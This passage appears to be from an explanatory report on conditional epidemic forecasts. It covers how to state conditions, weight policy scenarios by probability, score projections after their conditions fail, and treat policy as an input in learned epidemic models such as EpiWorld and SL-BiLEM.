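> If the rules in force on 1 March stay in place, people keep meeting as often as they did in February, and laboratories keep testing the same groups of patients, reported cases will reach about 16,400 a day on 29 March (95 per cent range 9,500 to 28,500). If the government closes schools and bars today, and this slows the epidemic as much as it did last spring, reported cases will be about 1,100 a day on that date. Both figures use cases reported up to 1 March. The range covers only uncertainty about the current growth rate. Neither figure applies once the rules on contact or testing change in any other way, or once a new variant passes 10 per cent of sequenced cases.

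The forecast for 8 March needs much less hedging. With a ten-day lag, even closures that start on 1 March do not affect the counts until 11 March, so the figure for 8 March is 2,014 with or without them.

The figure of 1,100 also depends on closures working as well as they did before. Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, point out that policymakers often assume, without saying so, that behaviour and other measures will be the same the next time. If people have already given up many of the contacts that closures would prevent, closures will reduce growth by less. In the example, closures cut the growth rate from 0.10 to −0.05 a day. If they cut it by only half as much, growth continues at 0.025 a day and the count on 29 March is about 4,260, nearly four times the published figure.

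Readers often drop the "if" from a conditional forecast, as they did with the British chart of 4,000 deaths a day, even though its heading stated the condition. In *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people in 46 countries, most of whom had taken part in COVID-19 policy discussions. Respondents most often reported passing on the effect of interventions (65 per cent), so conditional figures were in demand. But 47 per cent of respondents from low- and lower-middle-income countries reported that colleagues did not understand the modelling methods, against 3 per cent from high-income countries. The survey relied on volunteers and did not test whether readers remember conditions, so it is indirect evidence that long caveats will fail.

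Where the condition appears probably matters more than how long it is. The rewritten forecast puts the condition at the start of the sentence and gives a second figure next to 16,400. A journalist can still quote one figure without the other, but has to choose which.

### From scenarios to a forecast

A conditional projection does not include the probability that its condition will hold. Runge and colleagues describe how to turn a set of projections into a proper forecast. The scenarios must together cover the important uncertainties, and each needs a probability.

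Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the government closes schools and bars on 1 March. The mean forecast for 29 March is

0.4 × 1,105 + 0.6 × 16,445 = 10,309.

The average of the two projections is correctly given as about 10,300 cases a day, but neither projection is close to that figure. If both have the same proportional uncertainty, so that the lower one ranges from about 640 to 1,910, the chance of a count between 2,000 and 9,000 is under 2 per cent. The combined 95 per cent range is about 720 to 26,700, with very little probability near the middle.

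The median changes even more abruptly, from about 12,500 when the chance of closures is 40 per cent to about 1,450 when it is 60 per cent. If a forecaster publishes only the median, a small change in the political news could make it look as if they had changed their mind about the disease.

A hospital manager who must open extra wards if cases pass 5,000 a day needs to know that the chance of this is about 60 per cent. The minister who decides on the closures can't use that figure, because it includes a guess about the minister's own decision. The minister needs the difference between the two projections, 16,445 without closures and 1,105 with them. A forecaster who publishes both projections and the probability of closures gives both readers what they need, and anyone who disagrees with the 40 per cent can recalculate the forecast.

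Two scenarios may also be too few, because the timing of a measure can matter nearly as much as whether it happens at all. If the government closes schools and bars a week later, on 8 March, cases reach about 3,160 a day on 29 March. Splitting the 60 per cent into a 20 per cent chance of this delay and a 40 per cent chance of no closures lowers the mean from 10,300 to about 7,650.

The Scenario Modeling Hub did not publish probabilities for its scenarios. In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) later combined the scenarios into single projections and found them well calibrated overall. They list two possible refinements, weighting the scenarios and letting the combination change over time. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* describes a method for updating projections during a season by selecting the model runs that best match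 new data, tested on two American influenza winters.

Many epidemiologists dislike assigning probabilities to political decisions. They have no special skill at predicting what cabinets will decide, and a published 40 per cent chance of closures may look like lobbying for or against them. Climate modellers avoid the problem the same way the hub does. They project the effects of several emission pathways without estimating how likely each one is.

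The objection is a good reason to have someone else, such as a panel of political forecasters, supply the probability. It is a weaker reason to omit the probability, since readers who see only a "no change" figure may treat its condition as certain. If publishing the figure of 16,445 makes closures more likely, the probability must account for that effect.

### Scoring a projection after its condition fails

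Suppose the forecaster publishes only the two figures, 16,445 and 1,105, and the government then closes schools and bars on 8 March. The count on 29 March, about 3,160, is a fifth of one projection and nearly three times the other. Because neither projection's condition was met, these ratios show almost nothing about the model's quality.

With a ten-day lag, the closures do not affect case counts until 18 March, so the "no change" projection can still be tested on the days up to then. Its forecast for 18 March was 5,474 cases. The hub's evaluators followed the same principle when they discarded the weeks after a new variant arrived.

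For the later days, the modeller can run the same model again with the measures the government actually took. The evaluators recommend this as a complement to their own method. The modeller may enter the date and type of each measure but must not estimate its effect from the cases that followed, because the model would then be fitted to the data it is supposed to forecast. Published code and a time-stamped version, both on the EPIFORGE list, let others check that nothing else changed.

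*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* compares forecasts from the same epidemic model with changing contacts and with fixed ones. Its model, GABLE, uses a language model to estimate how French people of different ages would cut their contacts under given rules and case numbers, then feeds those estimates into the epidemic model. In 13 weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from autumn 2020, GABLE's average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 1,298. The epidemic model scored 2,443 with contacts held fixed at the latest estimates from mobility data. GABLE's 95 per cent intervals contained 96.2 per cent of outcomes.

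GABLE's forecasts held current policy fixed, and the largest errors were in forecasts made in the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before the second lockdown. Where the government tightened its rules after the forecast, projected contacts were 11 per cent higher after one week, and 50 per cent higher after four, than the language model's estimates under the actual rules. Where policy barely changed, the difference stayed below 3 per cent for two weeks. Given the policies that France adopted, but not the later admissions, the model reproduced the course of the epidemic.

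That suggests the October errors came mainly from the condition. But the test was retrospective and used language models from years after 2020, which may have learned from their training text how the French reacted to that lockdown. No model could have had that information at the time.

If a forecaster gave a probability for the policy, that can be scored too. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 40 per cent chance of closures scores 0.36 if they happen and 0.16 if they do not. Over many forecasts, scoring the policy separately shows whether a forecaster's errors come from misjudging what governments will do or how the epidemic will spread.

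Scoring only the projections whose condition held biases the evaluation. Governments tend to act when cases rise faster than expected, so the periods without new measures tend to be those when cases rose slowly. Even a good "no change" projection will look too high on average in those periods. Rerunning the model with the actual measures avoids this bias, because the periods when the government acted can then be scored too.

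A forecast can also have so many conditions that it can't be tested. If it has six, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding for a month independently of the others, all six hold only 26 per cent of the time. A forecaster with a poor record could then blame whichever condition failed. Runge and colleagues suggest choosing scenario axes that someone can eventually measure, but nobody could verify the hub's compliance axes. Uncertainties that nobody controls, like Omicron's severity in the British scenarios, usually belong in the forecast's range and not among its conditions.

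### Policy as an action in learned models

Some researchers now want policy to be part of what a model learns. A *world model*, an idea from robotics and game-playing AI, is a learned simulator that predicts how a situation will change after each possible action. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon and colleagues propose one for epidemics, with two main equations:

x(t+1) ~ P(x(t+1) | x(t), a(t))

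o(t) ~ Ω(o(t) | x(t), a(t−1)).

Here x is the true state of the epidemic, including infections, immunity and behaviour, which nobody observes directly. The policy, or action, is a, and o is what the health service counts. In the first equation, policy changes the epidemic. In the second, it also changes the counts, for example through testing rules. A policy-agnostic model is fitted to o alone. A model with both equations would need future government policy as an input, so its user would have to state which policy the forecast assumes.

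In their own small test, they trained a language model to predict whether hospitalizations in each American state would rise or fall the next week, and let other language models choose the policies for six weeks from 5 September 2022. Hospitalizations fell by 46.5 per cent in the simulation with GPT-4o-mini's choices, against the 37.1 per cent that occurred under the actual policies. But this compares a simulation with reality, and the simulator may overstate declines whatever the policies. A fair comparison would simulate the actual policies too.

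In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version that links neighbouring regions and allows for the delays between infection, hospitalization and death. A language model proposes measures, fixed public-health rules exclude some of them, and the world model simulates the results. When tested against real outcomes in COVID-19 and influenza data unlike the training data, the world model predicted peak sizes with a smaller error than any forecasting method they compared it with.

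The headline result is a cut in hospitalizations of up to 59 per cent, but the average cut across six language models was about 16 per cent, and both figures come from simulations. The system also searches for the measures that perform best in its own simulator, so it will tend to choose those whose effects the simulator overestimates.

*SL-BiLEM* describes a more constrained model, in which policy is a multiplier on the transmission rate:

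β(t) = β0 × m_policy × m_media × m_compliance.

The policy multiplier is 1 − ρs, where s is the strictness of the rules from 0 to 1 and ρ is the largest reduction that rules can achieve. For illustration, suppose ρ is 0.8 and the other two multipliers are ignored. With the German values from March 2020, β0 = 0.41 and γ = 0.12, advisory rules with s = 0.3 lower β to 0.31, so cases still grow at a rate of 0.19 a day. A lockdown with s = 0.9 lowers β to 0.115, just enough to stop the growth. The compliance multiplier is learned from data, under the constraint that people never become less careful as risk rises.

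In one experiment, researchers trained several models on data with no rules stricter than 0.3, then tested them on a sudden lockdown with a strictness of 0.9. The error of a neural network, which had been the most accurate model before the lockdown, rose by 1,142 per cent. The error of a standard epidemic model with a simple policy step rose by 120 per cent, and SL-BiLEM's rose by 53 per cent. Including a policy term therefore prevented much of the increase in error.

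The real data came from two 14-day outbreaks, one on a cruise ship and one in a boarding school, and from the records of an Illinois school district of about 8,000 people. In the school district, a simple model that cuts transmission once cases pass a threshold was slightly more accurate than SL-BiLEM. The researchers could check the estimated effects of policies only on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true effects. All 27 estimates were within 15 per cent of the true values.

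The model reportedly does worse when a measure is introduced gradually, as most are. Changing the baseline transmission rate by 20 per cent changed the estimated effect of a policy by up to 114 per cent, although the ranking of the policies stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs. A health ministry might reasonably use such a model to choose between two measures, but it could not yet rely on the model for exact figures, such as the 1,105 to be published beside 16,445.
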